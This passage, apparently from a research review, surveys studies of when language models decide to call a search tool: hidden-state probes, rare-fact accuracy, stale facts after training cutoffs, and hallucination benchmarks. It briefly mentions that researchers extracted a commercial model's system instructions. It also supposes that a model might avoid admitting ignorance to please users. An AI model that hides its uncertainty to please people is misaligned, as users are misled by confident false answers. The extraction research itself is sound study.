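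*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports a stronger signal. It labels a task as needing a tool if the model fails it when forced to answer without one. Across six models, probes reading the hidden state just before the model began to write predicted this label with an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.96. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen task that needs a tool gets a higher score than one that doesn't, so 0.5 is guessing. The paper proposes inserting a short sentence into the model's output to steer it towards or away from a call. The title still claims more than a probe can establish, for the reason just given.

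The definition of need also adds uncertainty, because a model has more chances to fail a question the more often researchers ask it. On TruthfulQA, the average share of questions that needed a search was 22.5% with five runs, 28.2% with ten and 31.4% with fifteen. Because the ten-run rule is so strict, Qwen3-8B's 146 skipped searches can't be counted as 146 false answers, and its miss rate could be higher or lower than 68%.

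Asking the models whether they need a tool leads to a different diagnosis. Cheng and colleagues had each model answer yes or no to whether a tool was necessary before it answered the question itself. Llama-3.1-8B answered no for all 817 TruthfulQA questions and then never searched, although it had searched on 220 of them without being asked about tools first. If its "no" counts as its belief, all of its skips came from a false belief rather than a failure to act.

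The other models' answers were little better; their correlation with actual need on TruthfulQA ranged from −0.04 to 0.19. Cheng and colleagues also found that asking a model about its need first changed its decision to search on 21% to 35% of TruthfulQA questions. So what a model says about its need may be a poor guide to what it does when it simply answers, but the probe's output isn't obviously a better measure of what the model "really" believes.

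### Need, reported need and benefit

Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind *Search Wisely*, separate these ideas more carefully in *To Call or Not to Call*. A model truly needs help if its closed-book answer falls below a quality threshold. Its perceived need is what it reports when asked, for example, whether it needs help or knows the answer. The benefit of a search is the model's score when forced to search minus its score without searching. They treat the model's decision to search as its judgement of that benefit.

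A model that needs a search benefits from it only if the search engine returns something useful and the model uses it properly. If its closed-book answer is already perfect, searching can't improve it and may make it worse. One model, without searching, wrote a fully accurate paragraph about the colour "Sky Blue". When given search results about Coventry City, a football club nicknamed the Sky Blues, it wrote about football instead, and its score fell from 1 to 0.58.

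Wu and colleagues tested six open models and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In the main task, they asked the models about 500 names taken from real ChatGPT conversations, using the form "In a paragraph, could you tell me what you know about CDA01?" (CDA01 is a device for measuring electric current). GPT-4o split each answer into claims and checked them on the web, and the score was the share it judged correct. An answer with no claims scored zero, so a refusal also counted as a need for help.

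The table shows the average scores of four of the models. "Best in hindsight" uses the search result only for questions where searching raised the score.

| | Never searches | Always searches | Own decision | Own search rate | Best in hindsight | Search rate in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 30% | 0.81 | 61% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0% | 0.88 | 51% |
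| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 100% | 0.83 | 57% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 32% | 0.94 | 39% |

GPT-5.5 searched nearly as often as the hindsight policy (32% of the time against 39%) but gained nothing over never searching, because it chose the wrong questions to search on. Some of the gap between its score and 0.94 is luck, however, because GPT-5.5 chose its words with some randomness, and the better of two noisy scores will be higher on average even if searching makes no difference.

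Wu and colleagues also give counts for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, from a repeat of the test with Perplexity's search engine. Searching improved the answer for 173 of the 500 names, and the model skipped the search on 94 of those (54%). It searched on only 65 of the other 327 (20%), so it was more likely to search when searching helped. In the 94 skipped cases, the closed-book answer either contained claims that GPT-4o did not confirm or made no claims. These cases are closer to overconfident skips than the 146 in the TruthfulQA test, though some may be refusals.

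The models went wrong in different ways. GPT-OSS-120B was fairly good at reporting when it needed help. It needed help on 350 of the 500 names in the main test but searched on only 30% of the 500, which looks like a failure to act on what it could report. GPT-5.5 sometimes overestimated and sometimes underestimated its need for help, which looks more like false belief. It also sometimes searched after reporting that it needed no help. Llama-3.2-3B searched every time, whatever it reported. Rewording the question about whether they needed help noticeably changed the models' reports, so these diagnoses depend partly on the prompt.

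Results from Mistral Small 3.1 suggest a third reason for skipping a search. It never searched for the 500 names and scored 0.70, when searching every time would have raised its score to 0.83. But it searched on 44% of another set of questions from real users, and on about 80% of short factual questions such as "Which country produces DaHong Pao?" A model that generally misjudged what it knows, or that recognized the need to search but could not act on it, should have trouble on all three tasks.

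The wording of the first task may be responsible. "Could you tell me what you know about" a thing sounds like a request for what the model already knows, and a model that takes it literally won't search. Five of the seven models searched on every one of the short factual questions, so the form of a request can matter a great deal. (In Pathirage and Srijomkwan's news test, a Mistral Small model mostly abstained when it skipped the search, which is a different failure again.)

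### A hidden signal beyond the wording

Wu and colleagues trained their own classifiers, small neural networks rather than linear probes, to predict true need from the last layer's hidden state. The AUROC ranged from 0.55 (Mistral Small 3.1) to 0.80 (Qwen3-30B-A3B) on the 500 names, from 0.54 to 0.67 on the real users' questions, and from 0.50 to 0.88 on the short factual questions. Most of these are well below the 0.89 to 0.96 in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, and they support the finding that need is hard to read on factual questions. A better classifier may exist, since Wu and colleagues didn't search for the best layer.

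They also trained a separate language model, T5-large, to predict need from the question's text alone. Comparing the two classifiers helps show whether the hidden-state one only picks up a question's wording. GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.78 on the names when it searched where its hidden state indicated need, and 0.71 when it searched where the text classifier did, with about 350 searches in both cases. The hidden-state classifier also did better for the other five open models. So the hidden states seem to contain information about what the particular model knows, beyond what T5-large could get from the wording. But T5-large is older and much smaller than most of the models tested, and a stronger text classifier might narrow the gap.

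Using the hidden-state classifier to decide when to search had mixed results. It raised Mistral Small 3.1's score on the names from 0.70 to 0.79, mostly because the model went from never searching to searching 73% of the time. A fairer test holds the number of searches fixed. With searches allowed on at most 40% of the names, Qwen3-30B-IT scored 0.78 when the classifier chose which names to search and 0.74 when the model chose. On the real users' questions, the classifier lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score from 0.57 to 0.50. It increased the share of questions searched from 38% to 68%, and searching often hurt that model there.

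Predicting whether a search would help was harder than predicting whether the model needed one, and giving the classifier a description of the tool didn't reliably improve its predictions of whether a search would help. Wu and colleagues point out that the need for a search depends only on the model and the question, while the benefit also depends on what the search engine will return.

### When not searching goes with right answers

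Shakya, Hartl and colleagues (2026) reach a much more favourable view of skipped searches in *Adaptive Retrieval helps Reasoning in LLMs*, a study of mathematics problems. They let Llama-3.1-8B search a collection of mathematical texts or worked problems while it reasoned through GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MATH-500, a harder set with five levels of difficulty.

The model searched on 7% of the GSM8K problems and 39% of the MATH-500 problems. When it did not search, it was right 84.2% of the time on GSM8K and 63.7% on MATH-500. Without a search tool, the same model reasoning step by step scored 82.1% and 44.2% on the full sets. Shakya and colleagues conclude that a decision not to search is a reliable sign of confidence and correctness.

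Part of the difference comes from which problems the model searched on. On MATH-500, it searched on 14% of problems at the easiest level and 60% at the hardest, so the problems it answered without searching were easier than average. The 63.7% covers only the problems answered without searching, while the 44.2% covers all problems.

You can roughly correct for difficulty by taking the accuracy of the model without a search tool at each level and weighting the levels by how many problems the searching model answered without searching. This gives about 48%, so the published difficulty levels account for only about 4 of the 19.5 points. The model may have recognised which problems within each level were hard for it, which would be a real ability to judge its own limits. The two set-ups also used different instructions, which could have changed its accuracy even on problems where it never searched.

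Either way, the figures show only that the model's decisions were better than random. It answered 306 of the MATH-500 problems without searching and got about 111 of them (36%) wrong. The overall score of 50.6% implies that it was right on only about 30% of the problems where it did search.

Few of those 111 errors would count as missed opportunities to search, as a false author's name does. On MATH-500, searching helped in 25 cases and hurt in 25, because a wrong answer in mathematics often comes from a reasoning error that no document can correct. This result fits the arithmetic findings of Cheng and colleagues, since difficulty is easier to see in a mathematics problem than in a question about an obscure person. It is weak evidence about whether a model will notice that it doesn't know who that person is.

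### Requiring evidence before accepting an answer

These methods all predict whether a search is needed from the model's hidden states or its own report. Software can also check whether the evidence supports the answer, regardless of the model's confidence. Bronder (2026) tested this in *Why Didn't It Check?*, using Qwen3-32B and small artificial tables.

Each table listed five candidates, and the model had to say whether exactly one qualified and, if so, which one. One relevant entry was marked as not supplied. The instructions stated that a missing entry meant "unknown", not "false". They also gave the entry's exact location and allowed the model to look it up once. If the evidence did not settle the question, the model could answer "not established".

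In the first experiment, the model faced 64 cases that needed the missing entry. It looked the entry up in 41 of them, answered "not established" in 2, and named a candidate without checking in the other 21. It was wrong in 10 of those 21 and right by luck in 11.

The checking rule did not use the correct answer. After the model named a candidate, the software tried every possible value of the missing entry. If different values led to different correct answers, the visible evidence could not support the model's claim, so the software looked up the entry and gave it to the model. This added 21 lookups. The model corrected all 10 wrong answers and kept all 11 that had been right by luck, which raised its score from 54 to 64 out of 64. Under the definition used for the four outcomes of a search decision, those 11 lookups were unneeded, but no rule that lacked the correct answer could have told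 them apart from the 10 that led to corrections.

In a larger experiment with 512 responses, Bronder tested whether a second chance to think was enough to make the model correct itself. In 33 of the responses, the model had named a candidate without the necessary evidence. He restarted each of these conversations from the same point with different lookup results. The model withdrew its answer all 33 times when the entry ruled it out and kept it all 33 times when the entry supported it. When the lookup returned a reply of the same format and length but with no information, the answer did not change in any of the 33 cases. By contrast, when Ni and colleagues challenged their models, the models lowered their stated certainty about both right and wrong answers.

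One of the model's written lines of reasoning resembles a failure to act on a recognised gap. The model wrote that the missing entry could change the result, then that the candidate shouldn't count because the entry was not confirmed as "yes", and it answered without looking the entry up. But this also looks like a reasoning error, because the model treated "unknown" as "no" after being instructed not to. The failure was also inconsistent. Bronder ran each of 256 prompts twice, and 29 of the 31 prompts that produced the failure did so in only one run.

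A second model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, looked up the entry in all 512 responses. An entry was missing in every case it was given, so this could reflect good judgement or a habit of always using the tool. Bronder, an independent researcher, did not release the data with the August 2026 preprint, and he makes no claim about how often the failure occurs in real use.

The rule is hard to apply to ordinary questions because it depends on the table marking what is missing. A question about who wrote *Lady Audley's Secret* doesn't indicate whether the author's name is missing from the model's parametric knowledge. Software could treat every answer without a source as unsupported, but it would then search on every question, and the model would no longer choose when to search.

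## Rare facts

The wording of a question doesn't show how often the answer appeared in a model's training text. "What is Winston Churchill's occupation?" and "What is Henry Feilden's occupation?" differ only in the name, and both men were politicians. Many documents describe Churchill as one, so a model has had plenty of chances to learn the fact. Far fewer mention Feilden, so a model may have learned nothing about him.

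The Feilden question still looks as easy as the Churchill one. Both can be answered in one word, and a model with no information about Feilden can still name an occupation, such as "soldier" or "lawyer". Language models learn by predicting the next word of a text, so a model with no specific memory of a person gives an answer that is usual for similar people. Suppose that 30% of the people with similar names in its training text were politicians, 25% were soldiers, and the rest had many different occupations. "Politician" would be the best guess, but it would be wrong for 70% of those people. The model would write the guess in the same kind of sentence it uses for Churchill.

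### How accuracy falls with rarity

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, measured this effect with PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions. They took facts from Wikidata, a public database, and turned them into questions with one template for each of 16 relations, such as "Who is the author of [subject]?" They measured a subject's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page. This took much less work than counting mentions in the training text, which OpenAI had not released for GPT-3.

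The table compares two of the ten models tested, GPT-Neo 20B (20 billion parameters) and the strongest version of GPT-3 in the test. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| | All questions | 4,000 least popular | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 20B | 25% | 16% | about 29% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 35% | 19% | about 41% |

GPT-3 beat the smaller model by about 12 points on the more popular subjects but by only 3 on the least popular. Mallen and colleagues concluded that scaling mostly adds facts about popular subjects and would not extend models' knowledge far into obscure ones. Those models are very old, so the figures are weak evidence of how many rare facts a current model knows.

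Some of the right answers were probably guesses. When a question asked which country a place was in, accuracy was high and barely depended on the place's popularity, because the country can often be guessed from the name. For questions about colour, models often gave the most common answer, such as red.

The same habit produces errors that sound reasonable. GPT-3 placed Pierre in France, but the question meant the city in South Dakota. It also credited the Marx Brothers film *The Cocoanuts* to Florenz Ziegfeld, a famous Broadway producer, instead of the film's producer, Walter Wanger.

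### Searching when the subject is obscure

Mallen and colleagues used popularity to decide when to search. Their rule works as follows.

1. For each relation, take three quarters of the questions and record the model's answers with and without a retrieved document.
2. Try every possible popularity threshold. Below it, use the answer with the document, and above it, use the closed-book answer.
3. Keep the threshold that gives the most right answers.
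4. Apply it to the remaining quarter of the questions.

They repeated this with 100 random splits and averaged the results. The thresholds differ between relations because a model may correctly name the countries of obscure towns but not the directors of obscure films.

This rule depends on a subject's page-view count rather than the model's judgment of what it knows, so a false memory like the one in the *Lady Audley's Secret* case can't prevent a search when the count is below the threshold.

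With the best version of the rule, GPT-3 answered 46.5% of the questions correctly, 5.3 points more than with the best method that treated every question the same way. Part of that gain came from having GPT-3 write its own background paragraph for some questions, which also raised the model's accuracy without a search.

A perfect rule would not have done very much better. With one retrieved paragraph per question, GPT-3's results were as follows.

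| | Right with the paragraph | Wrong with the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Right closed-book | 24% | 10% |
| Wrong closed-book | 17% | 49% |

Always searching gives 41% right answers (24 + 17), never searching gives 34%, and making the best choice for each question gives 51%. The retriever rarely found a document with the answer for questions the model got wrong both with and without search. When the model was right without search but wrong with it, the retrieved paragraph often described something else with a similar name. For example, GPT-3 correctly described Michael Shelley as a singer-songwriter, but called him a mathematician after reading about a mathematician of the same name.

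The rule also failed to prevent many overconfident skips. When Mallen and colleagues paired GPT-3 with a keyword-based retriever, the rule searched on 40% of the questions. GPT-3 got about 66% wrong closed-book, so even if every search had gone to one of those, 26% of the questions would still have had a wrong answer and no search. This happens because the threshold is chosen to maximise right answers. When the retriever is poor, searching adds few right answers, so the best threshold drops and the system keeps more closed-book answers, even if they are unreliable.

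A question about a popular subject can still ask for a rare fact. "Who taught Winston Churchill mathematics at school?" has a very famous subject, so a popularity rule would skip the search, even though few documents name the teacher. Setting a separate threshold for each relation reduces this problem for common relations like "father" or "place of birth". But a developer needs questions with known answers to fit each threshold, and people ask about far more than 16 relations.

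The software also has to identify which page's views to count. PopQA links every subject to its database entry, but a person asking about Michael Shelley doesn't say which Michael Shelley they mean. Mallen and colleagues add that page views change over time and may not match how often people discuss a subject on the web.

### Whether models ask for help with rare facts

Zhang, Fang and Chen (2024), in *RetrievalQA*, tested whether models request a search when they lack the answer. They collected 9,336 questions, mostly about rare facts, and gave them to GPT-4 without any documents. They kept a question only if GPT-4's answer shared no words with the correct one. That left 1,271 questions, including the one about Henry Feilden. Of these, 954 concerned rare facts, 242 recent news or fast-changing facts, and 75 the diaries of invented people.

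GPT-4 did better on rare facts than this selection might suggest. The collection included 1,399 PopQA questions about subjects with fewer than 100 page views a month, and the filter removed 740 of them (53%) because GPT-4's answer shared at least one word with the correct answer. Some of those answers were surely lucky guesses or only partly right. Because the filter keeps questions on which guessing fails, the closed-book error rate is much higher on RetrievalQA than on rare facts in general.

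The researchers asked each model whether it needed external resources to answer the question correctly, and supplied five documents if it said yes. They also assembled 1,514 easy questions that GPT-2, a tiny model from 2019, could answer from memory. The models got about 90% of these right without documents, so most of the searches they requested for them were unnecessary. The table's rates for easy questions are calculated from the combined results for both sets, and its last two columns cover only the hard questions.

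| | Asked to search, hard | Asked to search, easy | Right, own decision | Right, always searching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama (1.1B) | 39% | 42% | 15% | 28% |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 94% | 91% | 35% | 36% |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 80% | 86% | 26% | 36% |
| GPT-3.5 | 49% | 29% | 21% | 38% |
| GPT-4 | 68% | 16% | 38% | 46% |

GPT-3.5 skipped the search on 51% of the hard questions, and its accuracy was 21%, compared with 38% when it always searched. Not all of the skipped searches led to false answers, because the model sometimes answered "I don't know".

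Zhang and colleagues were surprised that the small models Phi-2 and Llama-2 asked for searches more often than the GPT models. The small models may have asked regardless of whether they needed to. Phi-2 asked to search on nearly every question, including the easy ones, and Llama-2 asked more often on questions it could answer than on those it couldn't. Only the two GPT models asked noticeably more often when they needed to.

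GPT-4's 68% is probably too high, though. To save money, the researchers tested it on only 50 questions from each of five sources, so rare facts made up 40% of its hard questions, compared with 75% for the other models. All the models were worse at recognising that they lacked a rare fact than that they lacked recent information. A question about this week's news often contains a clue that a model can't know the answer, whereas the Feilden question contains only a name.

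A model trained with Self-RAG, a design in which the model includes retrieval requests in its output, requested documents on only 0.4% of the hard questions when it made the decision itself. When the software instead searched whenever the model's probability of making a request passed a threshold, the rate was 0% with a threshold of 0.75, 23% with 0.5 and 100% with 0.25. A threshold that works for one model may be useless for another.

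Zhang and colleagues then added the current date and four examples to the prompt. Two examples were rare-fact questions that closely resembled the new question and that a model had answered wrongly. These were labelled as needing a search. The other two were easy questions, labelled as not needing one.

| | Hard: before | Hard: after | Easy: before | Easy: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 49% | 86% | 29% | 49% |
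| GPT-4 | 68% | 83% | 16% | 30% |

GPT-3.5 became better at telling the two kinds of question apart. Its rate of search requests rose by 37 points on the hard questions and by 20 on the easy ones. GPT-4's rate rose by about 15 points on both, so it mostly became more likely to search on any question. GPT-3.5's improvement came from the examples. It requested a search on 88% of the hard questions when given the examples but no date, and on only 37% when given the date alone.

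### When recognising a name leads to an answer

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic proposed a mechanism that could explain some of these errors. They traced the features of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that tends to appear with a particular topic or situation, such as basketball or an unfamiliar name.

When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it couldn't find a record of him. No well-known athlete has that name. Features associated with being unable to answer were active, and they seem to be active by default whenever a user addresses the assistant. Features for unfamiliar names strengthened them.

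When the researchers asked about Michael Jordan instead, features related to Jordan activated a group of "known answer" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" ones, and the model answered "Basketball". On this account, the model declines to answer unless it recognises something in the question.

The researchers tested the account by changing the features directly. When they strengthened the "known answer" features in the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they weakened the same features in the Jordan question, the model sometimes showed signs of uncertainty. But strengthening the "unknown name" features did not make it decline to answer the Jordan question. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, so the researchers think they found only part of the mechanism.

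A model can recognise a name without knowing the fact needed to answer the question. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers weakened these features enough, the model declined to answer. Without any intervention, it also declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher.

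If this mechanism is common, a model's own judgement has the same weakness as the popularity rule, because both depend on how familiar the subject is. The worst cases might then be obscure facts about fairly well-known people, while a completely unfamiliar name would be safer. GPT-3.5's results on RetrievalQA don't fully fit this explanation, because it often skipped searches about very obscure subjects. It is an older model from another company, and its training may have given it a weaker tendency to decline to answer.

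Ferrando and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found similar signals in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's hidden states down into separate features. Some features were active when the model recognised an athlete, film or other subject, and others when it did not. Strengthening these features could make the model refuse questions about familiar subjects or invent details about unfamiliar ones.

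These experiments are more persuasive than a working probe alone, because changing the features changed what the models did. But the models had no search tool and could only answer or decline, so it isn't clear whether the features that make a model decline would also make it search.

### Errors that don't feel like guesses

A model can also learn a false fact. In the forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, the same small Gemma model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when working in Arabic. Its features for recognising subjects still affected its behaviour in that case, even though the fact was wrong.

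Guesses and firmly learned errors need different checks. If a model is guessing Feilden's occupation, its probabilities are probably spread over several answers, and asking again may produce "soldier" one time and "lawyer" the next. Software can detect that disagreement and search. But a model that has firmly learned that the Eiffel Tower is in Dubai may give the same answer every time and state high confidence. Software that searches only when confidence is low would then skip the search, whether it measured confidence by the model's own statement, its word probabilities or the agreement between repeated answers.

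Rare facts may be especially prone to this kind of error, since a few misleading documents make up more of what a model reads about an obscure subject. Strong associations could have the same effect. Wilkie Collins was much more famous than Mary Elizabeth Braddon, which may be why the model gave his surname for *Lady Audley's Secret*. Software that catches such errors has to use something other than the model's confidence, such as the subject's popularity or a requirement to find a source for every answer.

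### How often current models guess

In the closed-book test AA-Omniscience, a model can decline by saying that it needs "more context or tools", which comes close to asking for a search. In the 2025 results from Jackson and colleagues, all but one of the 36 models attempted at least 65% of the questions, although none got more than 39% fully right. Their grading instructions include a sample answer to a question about which county contained the farm in a 1963 Arkansas court case. The model names Polk County, a real county in Arkansas, but the correct answer is Faulkner County. A model can easily name a county without knowing the case, just as it can easily give an occupation for Henry Feilden.

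Larger models generally got more answers right, but they did not consistently have lower hallucination rates (of the questions a model did not get fully right, the share it answered wrongly). Size seems to improve a model's recall of rare facts more than its ability to detect when it lacks one.

Hallucination rates vary widely among the 2026 models. Money.it's *Il modello più costoso del mondo è anche il più allucinato* reports 36% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 86% for GPT-5.5. Together with the models' net scores, these rates imply that Opus 4.7 declined or partly answered about 34% of all the questions, and GPT-5.5 about 6%. Opus 4.7 got fewer questions right (about 46% against 57%) but also fewer wrong (about 20% against 37%). The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin* reports a rate of 22% for xAI's Grok 4.20, a record low at the time.

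OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra had the highest net score, 44, in a ranking Artificial Analysis published before revising the test in October. Astra's accuracy was at most 65%, so its hallucination rate can't have been much above 60%, well below GPT-5.5's. On the revised test, Artificial Analysis gives Claude Opus 5.5 a net score of 48 and an accuracy of at most 66%, so its hallucination rate is at most about 55%. Both models' true rates could be much lower than these upper limits.

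A low hallucination rate doesn't prove that a model can distinguish questions it can answer correctly from those it can't. The lowest rate in the earlier ranking was 1%, for the small model MiniCPM5-1B, and a model that declined every question would score 0%. Such a model could work safely with a search tool, but it would search on every question.

Other closed-book tests help separate missing knowledge from faulty questions. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions on which GPT-4o scored below 50%. Some of its reference answers were wrong, which can make a model look overconfident when it is right. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) reduced the set to 1,000 cleaner questions. The Parametric test in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes only questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia, which most models have probably read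 during training. A wrong answer on this test therefore usually means that the model failed to learn or recall a fact that was in its training text.

None of these tests gives the model a search tool, so they measure its tendency to guess, not how often it skips a search, and GPT-5.5's 86% is not its miss rate. The two could differ a lot. For example, a model might avoid saying "I don't know" because that disappoints the user, yet search readily when it can, since it can still give an answer after searching.

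## Facts that changed after training

In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-2 who was governor of Pennsylvania in 2024. The model named Tom Wolf, who was governor when its training data ended in September 2022. Josh Shapiro replaced him in January 2023.

Unlike a guess about Henry Feilden's occupation, which has almost no evidence behind it, the answer "Tom Wolf" is based on plenty of evidence. Wolf took office in 2015, so the training data probably contained thousands of documents that called him governor and none that reported his successor taking over. The model learned the fact correctly, but it would probably give the same outdated answer every time with high confidence, just as it would if it had firmly learned a false fact. Confidence checks would therefore miss the error.

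The same confidence checks would have given the same results in September 2022, when the answer was right, because the model's weights haven't changed. How well the model recalls a fact therefore can't show whether the fact is still true.

### How good calibration goes stale

Suppose a model names the holders of 100 offices as of its training cutoff. It is 95% confident in each answer and right about 95 of them, so it is perfectly calibrated. If one office in five changes hands each year, about 76 of the answers are still right after one year and 61 after two. The model's confidence stays at 95%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy grows to 19 points and then to 34. If the system searches only when confidence is below 80%, it never searches, and after two years it gives 39 wrong answers.

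A system could correct for this by estimating the chance that each fact still holds:

Chance of being right now = confidence at the cutoff × (1 − yearly rate of change)^(years since the cutoff)

For the office-holders after one year, this gives 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, which is below the threshold, so the system searches. For the author of a Victorian novel, the rate of change is zero and the result stays at 0.95.

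The model needs more than its memory of a fact to judge whether the fact may have changed. The type of question gives a rough idea of how often the answer changes, and today's date shows how much time has passed since training. A word like "current" can also prompt a search, because it shows the question is about the present.

Elbadry and colleagues measured how confident models are in outdated answers. They asked six small open models 3,511 questions about heads of government, sports coaches, company owners and the chairs of organisations. The models' training cutoffs ranged from September 2022 to June 2024. Each question named a year, and the models had no search tool. The researchers measured uncertainty with entropy, which is zero when a model puts all its probability on one next token and rises as the probability spreads over more tokens.

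Average entropy was 1.12 for right answers about unchanged facts, 1.99 for outdated answers, and 2.93 for names that had never held the post, so the models were more confident in outdated answers than in invented ones. Flagging only answers above the 80th percentile of entropy missed an average of 55% of the outdated answers across the six models. About 31% of the outdated answers were more confident than the median right answer.

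That last figure would be about 50% if confidence carried no information about outdated answers, so it does seem to carry some. But among questions about years after the cutoff, entropy was no better than chance at separating changed facts from unchanged ones. Perhaps a late year in the question lowers a model's confidence whether or not the fact has changed.

A linear probe did much better on those later questions, with an AUROC between 0.83 and 0.95 on held-out facts. The models can't have read about events after their training, so the probe may pick up signs that a post often changes hands, such as traces of several recent holders. The models don't appear to use this information. When the researchers removed a direction associated with outdated answers from Llama-2's hidden states, none of 300 answers changed.

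### The type of question

*FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) introduced FreshQA, a set of 600 questions sorted by how often their answers change. Some answers almost never change, such as the breed of dog Queen Elizabeth II was famous for keeping. A second group has answers that change over several years, such as the number of vehicle models Tesla offers, and a third has answers that change within about a year, such as Brad Pitt's most recent film. A fourth group contains questions with false premises.

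The researchers tested 500 of the questions in April 2023. The table shows the share answered correctly under their strict rule, which required every claim in the response to be accurate and up to date. For the last row, they put Google results into the prompt for every question, so GPT-4 did not decide whether to search.

| | Never changes | Changes slowly | Changes fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, closed-book | 59% | 15% | 4% |
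| GPT-4, closed-book | 64% | 4% | 12% |
| GPT-4 with search results | 94% | 78% | 59% |

GPT-4's accuracy rose by 74 points on slowly changing facts, compared with 47 on fast-changing ones. A model may also be most likely to skip a search for slowly changing facts, because a question about Tesla's range can look like it asks for an ordinary fact, while one about someone's "most recent" film clearly needs fresh information.

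GPT-4's low accuracy reflects refusals as well as false statements. It refused to answer 60% of the fast-changing questions, while ChatGPT refused 16%. The strict rule also gave no credit for an answer qualified with "as of my knowledge cutoff", unless the fact had clearly not changed since. Even in 2023, GPT-4 could apparently recognise many questions that needed fresh information, but these models are too old to show how current ones behave.

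Developers can also tell a model which types of question need a search. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces instructions that its researchers extracted from OpenAI's o4-mini. The instructions required the model to browse for politics, sport, weather and many other topics. The model had to search even when a user asked for a picture of the current president, because "your knowledge is very likely out of date for this".

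The model can apply this rule even if it would confidently name a president from memory, because it only has to identify the question as one about a person in office. The instructions for GPT-4.1-mini covered some less obvious cases, such as using an outdated version of a software library. But developers can't list every kind of fact that might change, and a model still has to match each question to the list.

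### Words like "currently"

In *Look It Up*, Kale (2025) tested whether two commercial models search for facts that have changed. He started with questions about fixed, older facts and rewrote some to ask about the present. For example, "Who was the CEO of Company X in 2021?" would become "Who is the current CEO of Company X?" He kept 288 questions whose answers had changed since February 2025, the later of the two models' training cutoffs. He checked that the new answer appeared in the first one or two Google results.

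Kale tested OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 on 13 and 14 November 2025. He allowed up to two searches per question and gave the models no instruction about when to search. The counts of right answers in the table are calculated from the accuracy he reports.

| | GPT-5-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Searched, right | 197 | 175 |
| Searched, not right | 55 | 87 |
| Did not search, right | 0 | 0 |
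| Did not search, not right | 36 | 26 |

GPT-5-mini skipped the search on 12.5% of the questions and Haiku on 9%. Neither model got any question right without searching, because Kale chose questions whose old answers were wrong by November 2025. Every question was meant to need a search, so these percentages are also the models' miss rates.

The numbers of overconfident skips could be lower than 36 and 26, because Kale did not count abstentions separately. Kale's prompt was for a short, precise answer and didn't mention abstaining, so most of the skips probably led to false statements. He may also have counted some correct answers as wrong because their wording wasn't on his list of accepted answers.

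Most of the wrong or missing answers came after a search. GPT-5-mini skipped the search in 36 of its 91 failures, and Haiku in 26 of its 113. GPT-5-mini was right on 78% of the questions where it searched. If it had searched on the other 36 and been right equally often, its overall accuracy would have risen from 68% to 78%.

Kale says the questions contain words such as "currently", which would make the skips more surprising, but neither of the two sample questions he prints does. One is "Who is the Finance Minister of South Sudan?", which signals the present only through the word "is". The other asks who was Rwanda's environment minister before Bernadette Arakwiye. A model might have skipped the search more often on questions like these than on those with "currently", but Kale doesn't report the rates separately.

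The South Sudan question also combines a changed fact with an obscure one. A model may skip the search because it firmly remembers an earlier minister, or because it guesses a name. The 36 and 26 skips could include both kinds of error.

### News from after the cutoff

Pathirage and Srijomkwan tested how much models rely on time words, using 400 multiple-choice questions. Half covered common knowledge, such as which treaty regulates the trade in conventional arms. The other 200, such as which precious metal had fallen by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in India's capital, came from news articles published on 17 and 18 November 2025.

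Most of these news questions concern new events rather than changed facts. The model has learned no old answer to them, so it is more likely to detect that it lacks the answer. Pathirage and Srijomkwan tested five commercial products, each with and without its vendor's search tool: GPT-5 mini, xAI's Grok 4 Fast, Mistral Small, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The table gives the results on the news questions when search was available. It leaves out Gemini because the software marked every Gemini answer as having used a search, whether or not it had.

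| | Searched: right | Searched: abstained | Searched: wrong | Skipped: right | Skipped: abstained | Skipped: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 77.0% | 12.0% | 2.5% | 5.5% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 77.5% | 12.0% | 0.5% | 5.5% | 3.5% | 1.0% |
| Mistral Small | 19.9% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 22.0% | 47.1% | 10.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19.1% | 40.7% | 4.1% | 6.7% | 29.4% | 0.0% |

GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on about 92% and 90% of the news questions, but on only 1% of the common-knowledge ones. Each made two overconfident skips in 200 news questions. Mistral Small made 20 in 191, and it abstained after most of its other skips.

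The study summarises these decisions with two scores, each running from −1 to 1. The Net Awareness Score covers the news questions:

NAS = (searched and right − skipped without a sound answer) / news questions

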